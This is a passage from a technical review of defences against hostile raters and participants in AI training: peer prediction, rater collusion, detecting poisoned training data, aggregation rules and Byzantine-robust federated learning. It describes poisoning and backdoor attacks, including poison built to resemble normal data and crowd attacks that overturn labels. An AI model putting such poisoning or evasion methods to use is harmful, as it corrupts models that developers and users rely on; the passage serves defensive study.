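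The rule works well against lazy raters and lone liars. It can't distinguish two honest raters from two who reverse every answer, and Feng and colleagues note that this is impossible without outside information. The last row shows the more serious problem. Raters who copy the same chatbot agree perfectly when they answer the same question, but only by chance when their answers to different questions are compared, so they earn nearly three times as much as raters who think for themselves. Raters who always choose the longer reply earn just as much if that reply is equally likely to come first or second. Peer prediction therefore rewards any shared habit, and collecting more ratings can't remove the errors that shared habits cause.

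A saboteur who lies rarely also loses little pay. A rater who reverses a share $s$ of their answers earns $0.18(1-2s)$, so one who lies on 1% of the questions loses 2% of their pay.

Correlated agreement also assumes that the questions are alike. Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, give an example with three types of question in which honest raters would earn about −0.08 on average, while a rater who always gave the same answer would earn about 0.15. Their corrected rule compares agreement on each question with the agreement expected across the particular mix of other questions. It did better than other schemes in simulations based on user reports from a maps platform, but they did not try it on paid raters.

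### What happens when contributors collude?

Liu and Wei (2020), in *Incentives for Federated Learning*, adapt correlated agreement to classifiers that participants contribute to a shared project, and prove a limit on how many can be hostile. Let $\gamma$ be the hostile share. For yes/no questions, honesty still pays best on average if

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma} > \frac{1-\alpha^*-\beta^*}{1-\alpha-\beta},$$

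where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the honest group's error rates on the two kinds of question, and $\alpha^*$ and $\beta^*$ are those of the best possible classifier. If the honest group is as good as the best classifier, the right side is 1 and the rule tolerates any hostile share below half. That is the figure usually quoted, but it needs very accurate honest participants. If they are right 80% of the time and a perfect classifier exists, the right side is 1/0.6, and the limit falls to 37.5%. The hostile participants could know every answer and reverse it, so each of them would cancel more than one honest person.

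Liu and Wei tested the rule with 30% of participants hostile. On images of handwritten digits, honest reports still earned the most. On a harder set of photographs the pattern was less consistent, which they attributed partly to lower-quality answers used for comparison. Even a perfect result would show only that honest participants have no reason to start lying. Participants who want to damage the model may not care about the payment.

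Participants who do care about it may still collude. Two people can agree on a sequence of answers in advance and ignore the questions. Feng and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind, which bases payment on a fixed number of recent answers, can guarantee honesty from everyone who learns from experience, even if each learner ends up with no reason to regret their choices. They also prove that some common ways of learning from past rewards do settle on honesty under correlated agreement (or on both people reversing all their answers).

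The best-known experiment with people had discouraging results. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested an earlier scheme on nearly 2,000 online workers. (This Gao is not the one who measured over-optimisation.) Each player privately received one of two kinds of sweet and reported which it was. Under one rule, players earned $0.91 a round on average if they reported honestly and $1.50 if they all claimed to have M&M's. By the end, about 46% of the games had settled on everyone claiming M&M's and no more than 5% on honesty. The team then changed the rule to make such collusion harder or less profitable. Players mostly stopped colluding, but no game settled on honesty. When players instead received a flat $0.90 a round, two-thirds told the truth throughout.

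*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of the field, points out that this setting was unusually favourable to flat pay, because the players had many rounds to learn to coordinate and telling the truth took no effort. Rating two long answers about tax law takes effort that flat pay gives raters no reason to make. The review also describes two later trials, one with students grading each other and one with online workers, in which a newer scheme improved the data slightly but significantly.

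Much of the review's supporting evidence comes from experiments in which people were told, without explanation, that honesty would maximise their reward. In one, people asked how much of their earnings they would hypothetically donate said 77%, while people who really had to donate gave 44%. Those told that honesty paid best said 47%. The effect is large, but it comes from the message, not the payment formula, and the message is true only if everyone else is honest too.

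*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models, scoring a model's answer by how much it helps a group of expert models predict the other models' answers. If seeing the answer raises the probability an expert gives to another model's answer from 50% to 80%, the score rises by $\log(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.47. The paper proves that honest answers are an equilibrium, in which no model gains by changing its strategy alone, and that no other equilibrium gives a higher score. But an honest answer here is the one the model would give on its own, so models that learned the same false claim can all give honest answers that are wrong.

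### Automatic detection

Software can examine every record. Label-error finders train a model on part of the data, use it to predict the remaining labels, and flag records where it confidently predicts a different label. They are good at finding isolated mistakes. A consistent set of planted records is harder to find, because if some of them are in the model's own training data, the model learns to predict the planted labels. Models trained on other data, such as the reward models in Yeh and Li's committee, can avoid this problem.

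Other filters use a model's internal activity. The model turns each record into a long list of numbers, and poisoned records that share a trigger may shift those numbers in the same direction. Charikar and colleagues describe a similar filter for estimating averages, by Diakonikolas and colleagues, which finds the direction in which the data varies most and treats unusually large variation as a sign of outliers. Suppose that clean records have a variance of 1 in some direction, and that a share $\varepsilon$ of the records is displaced by $\delta$ standard deviations. The total variance becomes

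$$1+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2.$$

If 1% of the records are displaced by $\delta = 10$ standard deviations, the variance doubles and the poison is easy to detect. If only 250 documents in a billion are displaced that far, the variance rises by 0.0025%, too little to notice. Attackers can also make $\delta$ small by writing poison that resembles normal data, which is probably why most detectors in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) found nothing, even though about 2% of the records were poisoned.

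A language model can review documents much as a human auditor would. If it caught 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean ones, then in the corpus of a billion documents it would flag about 248 of the 250 poisoned ones, along with a million clean ones. A developer who only wants a safe corpus can delete everything flagged and lose 0.1% of the text, though the loss may be uneven if the model tends to flag particular dialects or subjects. Finding the attacker would mean ruling out about 4,000 clean documents for each poisoned one.

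The 99% figure is an assumption, and it is too high for well-disguised poison, since the language model judge in the 2026 test was among the detectors that mostly failed. A reviewer that reads one record at a time also can't detect a pattern that appears only across records, such as the 90 individually harmless details that together pointed to Hitler.

Developers can also work backwards from bad behaviour. Influence methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output, roughly by checking whether training on that example makes the output more likely. Developers can use them to trace one strange answer to a short list of suspect documents. But someone has to see the strange answer first, which is unlikely with a backdoor. Attackers can use the same kind of calculation, as Pathmanathan and colleagues did to choose which records to poison.

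### Provenance and the law

*Provenance* means a record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. The basic tool for checking it is the hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different code. A public dataset that consists of web addresses can include a hash of each page, so that developers who later download the pages can reject any that don't match. This stops an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces its contents, but it also rejects pages whose owners have made harmless edits. A digital signature also proves who vouched for the file. If the rating software signed each choice as the rater made it, nobody could reverse the stored choice without being detected, which matters because raters seldom notice such a change themselves.

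These tools prove where data came from, but not that it is accurate. If someone vandalises a Wikipedia article just before the site copies it, the hash will match the vandalised version. A planted comment can sit on a genuine page, so its recorded address will be correct. A dishonest rater's signature is valid on every false vote, and a signed copy of UltraFeedback would still have contained its scoring bug. Source records are most useful after someone finds bad data, because a developer can then use them to find and remove everything else from the same contributor.

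In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, some from other countries, published joint guidance on AI data security, with no penalty for organisations that ignore it. According to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, the guidance advises federal agencies, companies and operators of critical infrastructure to verify the provenance of data when they collect it and to carry out quality controls.

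Articles 10 and 15 of the European Union's AI Act impose duties only on systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or in running a power grid. According to Segre's *Envenenar la IA*, a Spanish newspaper article, Article 10 requires rigorous data governance, including checks on where data came from and how it was collected, and Article 15(5) requires systems to resist attempts to manipulate their training data. These duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A general chatbot isn't automatically high-risk, so the raters and web pages that supply its training data may fall outside both articles.

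## How should ratings be combined when some raters lie?

Checks will miss some dishonest raters, so developers also need an *aggregation rule* (a procedure for combining many ratings into one result) that works when some ratings are lies. The simplest is a majority vote. If five raters answer a question independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time.

If two of the five raters agree to give the wrong answer and the others are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right only when all three others are, which happens 51% of the time ($0.8^3$). Adding raters doesn't help if the colluders' share stays the same. In a large crowd where 40% lie together, 48% of the votes go to the right answer ($0.6 \times 0.8$), so the majority is nearly always wrong. Majority voting fails once colluders exceed 37.5% of the crowd, and Liu and Wei's payment rule has the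 same limit for raters of this accuracy.

Combining ratings can help only when several people rate the same item. An attacker who writes the prompts for a backdoor may be the only person who rates them.

### Estimating who is reliable

Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that majority voting implicitly assumes raters are equally reliable and independent. Giving good raters more weight would be better, but a developer who doesn't know the right answers doesn't know which raters are good either. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) found a way to estimate the answers and the raters' reliability together. They were studying errors in patient records, where the true answer may never be available.

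Their method starts from a guess at each answer, such as the majority's. It scores every rater against those guesses, works out the answers again with more weight on the accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Suppose raters A to E answer ten yes/no questions, and A and B always give the same answer:

| Questions | Who sides with A and B | Majority answer |
|---|---|---|
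| 3 | C, D and E | The answer all five gave |
| 6 | One of C, D and E (each of them twice) | A and B's |
| 1 | Nobody | C, D and E's |

A and B match the majority on nine questions out of ten, and C, D and E each match it on six. The first estimates of their accuracy are therefore 90% and 60%. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, the odds that A and B are right on the last question are

$$\frac{0.9^2 \times 0.4^3}{0.1^2 \times 0.6^3} = 24 \text{ to } 1,$$

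even though the other three outvote them. Scoring everyone against the revised answers raises A and B to about 98% and lowers the others to about 51%, barely better than a coin flip. (The full method estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, which helps with a rater who is too quick to call things harmful.)

The method works well against raters who lie most of the time. A rater who is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one who is right 80% of the time, because the developer can reverse the first rater's votes. In the opening example, the two colluders who always lie match the majority less often than the honest raters do (49% against 71%), so after a few rounds the method treats their votes as evidence for the opposite answers, which are the right ones.

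*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which two of twelve annotators were adversarial. With five labels per item, majority voting was 87.3% accurate and the Dawid-Skene method was 94.4% accurate. Without the adversaries, the Dawid-Skene method's lead shrank to between 3 and 3.5 percentage points.

### How colluders come to look reliable

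Raters A and B may have agreed on all ten questions because both are good or because one copied the other. The Dawid-Skene method cannot distinguish these cases because it assumes that raters make errors independently, given the true answer.

Suppose two of five raters copy every answer from the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, and the other three work alone and are just as accurate. The first round of scoring estimates the copiers' accuracy at 89% and the others' at 79%. From then on the two copiers outweigh the other three, so the combined answer is always the chatbot's and is right 80% of the time, whereas a plain majority vote would have been right 90% of the time.

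Saboteurs can exploit this. Suppose the two saboteurs answer 90% of the questions correctly and tell the same lie on the other 10%. They now score 94% in the first round, against 80% for the honest raters, and their lie wins even when all three honest raters reject it. Under majority voting, the lie would have failed about half the time.

*Attack under Disguise* (2018) describes an attack on the Dawid-Skene method in which the attackers agree with honest workers on items where they are unlikely to change the result. It assumes that the attackers know which aggregation rule is used. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption, and its attackers plan against a stand-in rule instead. They can also choose which items to label, so they can concentrate on those where honest workers are divided.

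The team tested the attack on four collections of real crowd labels and eight aggregation rules. One test always used five attackers, each of whom labelled half the items. The last column shows the average share of correct answers that the attack overturned when the stand-in was the Dawid-Skene method or a close relative. The share of labels is calculated from the sizes of the datasets.

| Task | Attackers' share of workers | Attackers' share of labels | Correct answers overturned |
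|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events in a text | 6.2% | 20% | 26% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 3.0% | 20% | 41% |
| Sentiment of company reviews | 5.6% | 11% | 11% |
| Whether two listings are the same product | 2.8% | 45% | 55% |

The attackers were a small minority of the workers, but they cast a large share of the votes. In the product task, each item had only three honest labels, so five attackers who labelled the same item could outvote the honest workers. Limiting how many items one person may label would have weakened this attack more than a better aggregation rule would.

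The team also found that the attackers could pass hidden test questions. Across the four tasks, they scored slightly higher on average than normal workers (82% against 81%), though about nine points lower on two of the tasks. They would still have passed any test lenient enough for most honest workers to pass.

The attack depends on knowing how other people voted. When the attackers could see the honest labels on only 30% of the items, and labelled only those, they overturned fewer than 2% of the correct answers on every task. Paid raters usually can't see each other's work, so keeping votes private is an easy defence.

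### When most raters may be hostile

If most raters lie, no way of weighting the votes can help unless the developer has some other evidence. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows that a small amount of such evidence can be enough. In its basic setting, $n$ workers rate $n$ items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. At least a fraction $\alpha$ of the workers are reliable, meaning their ratings match the manager's on average and their errors are independent. The others can do anything, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave. The manager doesn't know who is reliable but can rate a few items personally. The aim is to find the best fraction $\beta$ of the items, or a set whose average quality is at most $\varepsilon$ lower.

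Leaving out constants, they prove that this is possible with 99% probability if each worker rates $k$ random items and the manager rates $k_0$, where

$$k \approx \frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\varepsilon^4}, \qquad k_0 \approx \frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\varepsilon)}{\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

Neither number depends on $n$. As in the semi-verified model, the reliable workers form one large group, because they rank the items in roughly the same way, and a crowd of any size has room for only $1/\alpha$ such groups. Checking a group against a random sample of the manager's ratings works like an opinion poll, where the sample needed doesn't grow with the population. The workers' load stays constant because each new worker brings another $k$ ratings, so the ratings keep pace with the items. (With more items than workers, the load grows in proportion to items per worker.)

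The groups are hard to find because two workers in a large crowd will almost never have rated the same item. The algorithm therefore fills in a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item, marking the items that each worker would put in their top fraction $\beta$. The reliable workers' rows should be nearly identical, so the algorithm looks for a table that fits the ratings and contains a lot of repetition. It does this by limiting the table's nuclear norm, a measure of how many distinct patterns the table contains. It then uses the manager's ratings to identify the best rows, averages them, and turns the average into a list of items.

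Each rater's row may mark at most a fraction $\beta$ of the items. Without this cap, a spammer who gave top marks to a random half of the items would have more influence than an honest worker who gave top marks to only a tenth.

Protection against a larger hostile share costs the workers much more than it costs the manager. These are the figures for $\beta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, again without the constants:

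| Reliable workers ($\alpha$) | Ratings per worker, proven | Ratings per worker, hoped for | Manager's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160,000 | 140 | 740 |
| 20% | 2.5 million | 800 | 920 |
| 10% | 20 million | 2,300 | 1,060 |

Even in the first row, each worker would have to rate about as many items as there are comparisons in all of HH-RLHF. A load that doesn't grow with the crowd is an advantage only when there are hundreds of thousands of workers, since workers in a smaller crowd would run out of items before reaching that load. Steinhardt and colleagues say their bound is probably not the best possible, and the third column uses the formula they suggest might hold. *A Data Prism* needs only a few items per evaluator, but it assumes a simpler model in which all good evaluators have the same error rate.

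The theorem uses only rankings, so it allows for harsh and lenient raters, but its guarantee is weaker when reliable raters are less accurate. If they match the manager's yes/no judgement 60% of the time, the guaranteed error is $6\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. The theorem also assumes that raters make independent errors, which is harder to satisfy because real raters tend to share a preference for long answers. That preference would then influence which raters the manager trusts.

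### Combining experts on a single question

Methods that learn from raters' track records give attackers a reason to build good ones. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, instead study a rule for combining ratings on one question at a time. In their example, five judges score an athlete, and some may have been bribed to raise or lower the score.

Each expert reports "high" or "low". The honest experts are all equally accurate, but their errors may be correlated in any way. Up to $k$ of the $n$ experts are hostile. They know the truth, see all the other reports and can collude. Guo and Kong look for the rule with the smallest worst-case *regret*, the extra error compared with that of someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how they are correlated.

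For absolute error, the best rule discards the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest reports and averages the rest. With ten experts of whom two may be hostile, six reports of "high" give a forecast of $(6-2)/6$, or 67%, and eight or more give 100%. For squared error, the best rule is similar. Plotted against the number of "high" reports, its forecast is flat at both ends with a straight line between.

The regret depends on the hostile share $\gamma$ and not on the number of experts, so a bigger panel is no safer if the same proportion is corrupt. The part of the regret due to the attackers grows in proportion to $\gamma/(1-2\gamma)$ for absolute error and $\gamma/(1-2\gamma)^2$ for squared error. Raising the hostile share from 10% to 20% multiplies the first by 2.7 and the second by 3.6. The rules are optimal only while the hostile share stays below a limit that depends on how informative the experts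 are.

In an experiment that combined the outputs of image classifiers, the rules did better than averaging or majority voting, particularly for squared error. Majority voting also did well for absolute error. The developer has to guess $k$, and the rules do not account for some experts being better than others. Guo and Kong also show that when experts can give more varied reports, a small hostile group can do serious damage.

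### Raters who exaggerate

Some raters may exaggerate their scores to make the model suit them, without wanting to harm it. Suppose five raters think a response deserves 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 out of 100. The mean and the median are both 50. If the last rater reports 100 instead of 70, the mean rises to 56 but the median stays at 50. The rater who believes 40 also couldn't lower the median by reporting 0. Either rater could move the median only by reporting a score on the other side of it, which would push the result further from what they want.

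A rule is *strategyproof* if no rater can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The median is strategyproof for a single score, but it ignores how strongly people feel. If three raters say 45 and two say 0, the median is 45, and it would still be 45 if the two had said 44.

The usual way to train a reward model is to pool all raters' comparisons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites earlier work showing that this acts like a Borda count, where an option earns a point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose three raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and two rank them B, A, C. A wins by 8 points to 7. If the two who prefer B claim that A is worse than C, A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7, even though most raters prefer A to B and nobody believes C is better than A.

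Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem when raters want different things from the model. They judge a model by its average benefit to the raters. In one of their examples, each of two raters cares about a single feature, say accuracy for one and warmth for the other. One way of answering scores ½ on both features, and another scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the first way of answering is chosen, and the average benefit is ½. If the rater who cares about accuracy pretends to dislike warmth, the second is chosen. That rater's benefit rises to ¾, the other's falls to 0, and the average falls to ⅜. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues also prove that, for one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

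They also prove that removing the incentive to lie can greatly reduce the benefit to raters. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit, however much data it has. The proof uses a classic voting theorem, under which a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. With five raters, 80% of the benefit possible with honest ratings could be lost. This worst case requires extreme disagreement, where what suits one rater is worthless to the others. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses random dictatorship, which picks a rater at random and follows them, as its main example of a strategyproof rule.

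A developer who accepts a small incentive to lie can do better. Kleine Buening and colleagues estimate each rater's preferences separately, take the median for each feature, and choose the model that does best under the least favourable estimates consistent with the data. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. The loss in average benefit is at most about

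$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

leaving out constants and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible answers. More raters improve the first term and worsen the second. To keep the second as small as the first, $n$ has to be about $k^3$, so ten raters need 1,000 comparisons each and a hundred need a million each. These are upper bounds, so the method might need less in practice, but the main text offers proofs and no experiments.

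The guarantee also assumes that a model can combine the features in any proportions, so it never has to give up warmth to gain accuracy. This removes the trade-off that made lying worthwhile in the example. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses a different method, which limits how much a group could gain by misreporting and gives it no reason to lie about its favourite answer.

### Disagreement or error?

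The methods that estimate accuracy assume that each question has a right answer. Many questions about chatbot replies have none, and nearly all the disagreements among Yeh and colleagues' readers came from honest differences. Developers have not agreed on how to handle such disagreement. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), current projects differ strikingly in how they choose raters and combine their judgements, and often don't explain why.

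One way to tell opinion from error is to check whether a rater is consistent. Someone who gives the same answer to the same question a month later probably means it, while someone who doesn't may have had no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed two preference datasets this way. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Those raters' answers leaned one way, so removing them changed the values in the data as well as the amount of noise. If they had answered at random in both directions, the averages would have changed much less.

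Another test is whether the disagreement follows some feature of the raters, such as their age, language or religion, since random mistakes don't. But raters who share the same deadlines and instructions may also lean the same way for reasons unrelated to their values. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) calls this a plausible source of distortion that still needs testing, and notes that it reduces the effective number of raters. By a standard formula, if the errors of 100 raters have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as nine independent raters.

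Methods that treat a minority view as noise can discard it or even count it as evidence for the opposite view. Suppose a fifth of the raters find a certain kind of joke offensive, and a typical minority rater agrees with the consensus on only 30% of the items. The Dawid-Skene method would rate this person as usually wrong and count their votes in reverse, so each time they called a joke offensive, the estimated odds that it was harmless would more than double. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues would discard the whole group if the manager shared the majority's taste, because it defines reliable raters as those who agree with the manager. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting under-represents some social groups and that models trained on the results inherit the bias.

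Developers can avoid some of this by training for several groups separately. MaxMin-RLHF, for example, trains a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. But Kleine Buening and colleagues show that raters can manipulate this method too, and an attacker could pose as a neglected group. A disciplined group of attackers would pass both tests above, since its members would answer consistently and differ systematically from everyone else. To distinguish them from an honest minority, the developer needs to know more about the raters than their votes, such as how they were recruited and whether they are separate people.

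## How can many participants train one model when some are hostile?

When several hospitals train a model together without sharing patient records, the server that combines their model updates never receives those records. Its operator therefore cannot audit a sample, hide test questions in the data or delete a false entry. By comparison, a developer who suspects a rater can at least read the rater's votes.

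In *federated learning*, many participants train one model together. In each round, the server sends the current model to the participants. Each one trains it briefly on its own data and returns an *update*, the list of resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, applies the result to the model and begins the next round. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists three uses: word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri, and credit scoring at the Chinese bank WeBank. It distinguishes *cross-device* training, where the server picks a few phones per round from thousands or billions, from *cross-silo* training, where up to about a hundred organisations take part in every round.

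A hostile participant can feed false records to the ordinary training software (data poisoning) or replace the software and send any numbers it chooses (model poisoning). Researchers call a participant *Byzantine* if it may send anything, including false values coordinated with other participants. The term comes from 1980s research on how networked computers can reach agreement when some fail in arbitrary ways.

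### One participant can move an average anywhere

Servers usually combine updates by averaging them, giving more weight to participants with more data. Suppose ten participants have equal weight and the model has one parameter. Nine send an update of 1 and the tenth sends −100. The average is −9.1, so the model moves a long way in the wrong direction. The tenth participant could have produced any average $U$ by sending $10U - 9$.

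Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates can tolerate even one Byzantine participant. Changing the weights doesn't help, because a participant with a small weight can send a larger update.

The median of the same ten updates is 1, and it would still be 1 if four of the ten were hostile. Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of outliers that can make a rule fail (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*). The average has a breakdown point of effectively zero, because one participant can make it fail however many others there are. The median's is one half, the highest possible unless the server has more information about the data, such as a trusted sample.

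### Rules that limit each participant's pull

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the updates, each a list of $d$ numbers, and let $f$ be the largest number of hostile participants that the server is meant to withstand.

The *coordinate-wise median* takes the median of each parameter separately. The *trimmed mean* discards the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values for each parameter and averages the remaining $n-2f$. Both require $f < n/2$.

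The *geometric median* treats each update as a single point and looks for the place with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\arg\min_{v} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|x_i - v\|.$$

The ordinary average of the participants' updates minimises the sum of squared distances to them, so an update twice as far away pulls twice as hard. The geometric median minimises the sum of the distances themselves, so every update pulls equally hard however far away it is, and a hostile minority gains little by sending enormous updates.

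Blanchard and colleagues proposed *Krum*, which selects one participant's update and ignores the rest. It gives each update a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $x_i$, and it outputs the update with the lowest score. It requires $n > 2f+2$. With seven participants, two of them hostile, each update is compared with its three nearest neighbours. A hostile update has only one accomplice, so at least two of its three neighbours are honest, and it can score well only by staying near honest updates.

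*MultiKrum* averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a slightly changed version that counts more neighbours in each score and tolerates any $f < n/2$.

### How close to the honest average can a rule get?

Even below its breakdown point, a rule can be some distance from the right answer. The usual measure compares the rule's error with the honest participants' disagreement among themselves. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define a robustness coefficient $\kappa^*$ as the worst case, over all possible updates and all choices of who is honest, of

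$$\frac{\|F - h\|^2}{V},$$

where $F$ is the rule's result, $h$ is the average of the honest updates and $V$ is their variance, the average squared distance between an honest update and $h$. A coefficient of 4 means that the result can be up to twice as far from the honest average as a typical honest update is.

No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. Suppose that two of ten participants are hostile, and that eight send 0 and two send 1. If the hostile participants sent 1, the honest ones all agree and the server should return 0. But if the hostile participants sent 0, the honest average is 0.25. The server can't distinguish these cases, so returning 0 risks an error of 0.25. The square of that error, divided by the honest variance of 0.1875, is one third, which equals $f/(n-2f)$ for $n=10$ and $f=2$.

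The table compares this limit with the best proven upper bounds on the coefficient, calculated from formulas given by Bareilles and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues.

| Rule | 10% hostile | 20% hostile | 40% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value possible for any rule | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 | 2.7 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5.1 | 7.1 | 36 |
| Krum | 6.6 | 7.8 | 17.5 |
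| MultiKrum ($m = n-f$) | 2.6 | 4.4 | 17.3 |

These ceilings come from different proofs, some looser than others, so a lower figure doesn't prove that a rule is better. The figures for Krum and MultiKrum come from Bareilles and colleagues. Practitioners had preferred MultiKrum for years, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* had proved a related guarantee for a modified version of the rule, but nobody had put a ceiling on MultiKrum's own robustness coefficient. For Krum, researchers had believed the earlier analysis in *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) to be tight, but its ceiling was slightly higher than the new one (8 with a fifth of participants hostile). Bareilles and colleagues also show that when fewer than a third of participants are hostile, MultiKrum's coefficient is at least four times the lowest possible value, so a better rule may exist.

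Because Krum copies one participant's update, its result can be about as far from the honest average as a single honest update, even when almost nobody is hostile. When Shejwalkar and colleagues trained an image classifier across 1,000 participants with differing data, plain averaging reached 86.6% accuracy, MultiKrum 86.2% and Krum 46.9%.

### What changes with millions of parameters

The median protects a long list of numbers less well than it protects one number. If honest values for each parameter follow a normal distribution and a tenth of the participants are hostile, the hostile participants can shift the median by about 0.14 standard deviations by always sending high values. In a model with a million parameters, they can do this to every parameter, for a combined shift of $0.14 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 140 standard deviations.

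Rules that compare whole updates have a related problem. In a model with a million parameters, an honest update is typically about 1,000 standard deviations from the average, because it differs a little in every parameter. A hostile update could be equally far from the average but deviate only in one harmful direction, so distance alone would not reveal it.

Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, ask what a server can guarantee about its result whatever the data looks like. A natural guarantee is that the result will be some weighted average of the honest updates. This is hard to ensure even with two parameters. Suppose three participants send updates that form the corners of a triangle, and one of them is hostile. Every weighted average of the two honest updates lies on the side that joins them, but the server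 doesn't know which side that is, and no point lies on all three. In general, with $n$ participants and $d$ parameters, the guarantee requires fewer than $n/(d+1)$ hostile participants. With a million parameters and fewer than a million participants, the server could tolerate none.

Cambus and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee, which allows the result to be up to $c$ times the radius of the smallest ball containing all the honest updates from that ball's centre. Keeping the result inside the ball ($c=1$) is still nearly as demanding as the original guarantee. With $c$ slightly below $\sqrt{2}$, a majority of honest participants is enough, and some common rules, including the geometric median, meet the condition, each with its own constant $c$. This explains why such rules work in practice although they fail the stricter guarantee. But the ball is very large when there are many parameters,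 so an attacker can still move the result a long way in one chosen direction while staying inside it.

*Spectral filtering*, a method from robust mean estimation in statistics, deals with this. It applies the variance filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues to the updates. The filter finds the direction in which the updates vary most, removes those furthest out in that direction, and repeats. The attack that shifted the median by 140 standard deviations would make the variance in its direction about 1,800 times the normal level. If the filter continues until no direction has more than twice the normal variance, then even if a tenth of the remaining updates are hostile, they can shift the average by only about a third of a standard deviation, however many parameters the model has.

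This works well when the server has at least as many updates as parameters. If it collects only 50 updates for a model with a million parameters, the variance in some directions will be around 20,000 times the normal level by chance, which would hide the attack. Servers can search random subsets of the parameters instead. Shejwalkar and colleagues list one such rule, divide-and-conquer, which scored 86.1% on the same image task.

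### Attacks that stay inside the honest spread

All of these rules are good at removing updates that differ sharply from the rest, so attackers send updates closer to the honest ones. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with five participants and one parameter. Three honest participants send updates of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, so the parameter should increase. Two hostile participants send −4 and −2, which makes the median of the five −0.1. The median limits the damage, but the parameter still moves the wrong way. The hostile pair could have had the same effect by sending −0.2 each, and those updates would have looked ordinary.

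Krum can also fail, because it favours updates with close neighbours, and hostile participants who coordinate can submit updates that are closer to each other than the honest ones are. Its original guarantee requires the honest updates to vary little compared with the size of the true step. That condition tends to fail late in training, when the steps are small but the updates are still noisy.

Small deviations also accumulate if they always push in the same direction. A push of 0.14 standard deviations is about the size of the ordinary noise in an average of 50 honest updates, so the server can't tell it from chance in any single round. But the noise partly cancels from round to round, so after 100 rounds the push has added up to 14 standard deviations and the noise to about 1.4.

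### Honest participants with unusual data

Robust rules treat an unusual update as evidence of hostility, but in federated learning honest participants often send unusual updates because their patients, customers or habits differ. Suppose one of five hospitals treats a rare disease, and its update would raise a parameter by 1 while the other four would leave it unchanged. Averaging the updates raises the parameter by 0.2, so the shared model learns something about the disease, whereas taking the median leaves the parameter unchanged and the model learns nothing about it. Similarly, methods that estimate raters' reliability treat a minority as unreliable when its sense of humour differs from the majority's.

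More training doesn't solve the problem. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness*, analyse a method in which the server takes steps of a fixed length in the direction that a robust rule gives. After $K$ rounds, the remaining slope of the error (zero would mean that training had finished) is at most about

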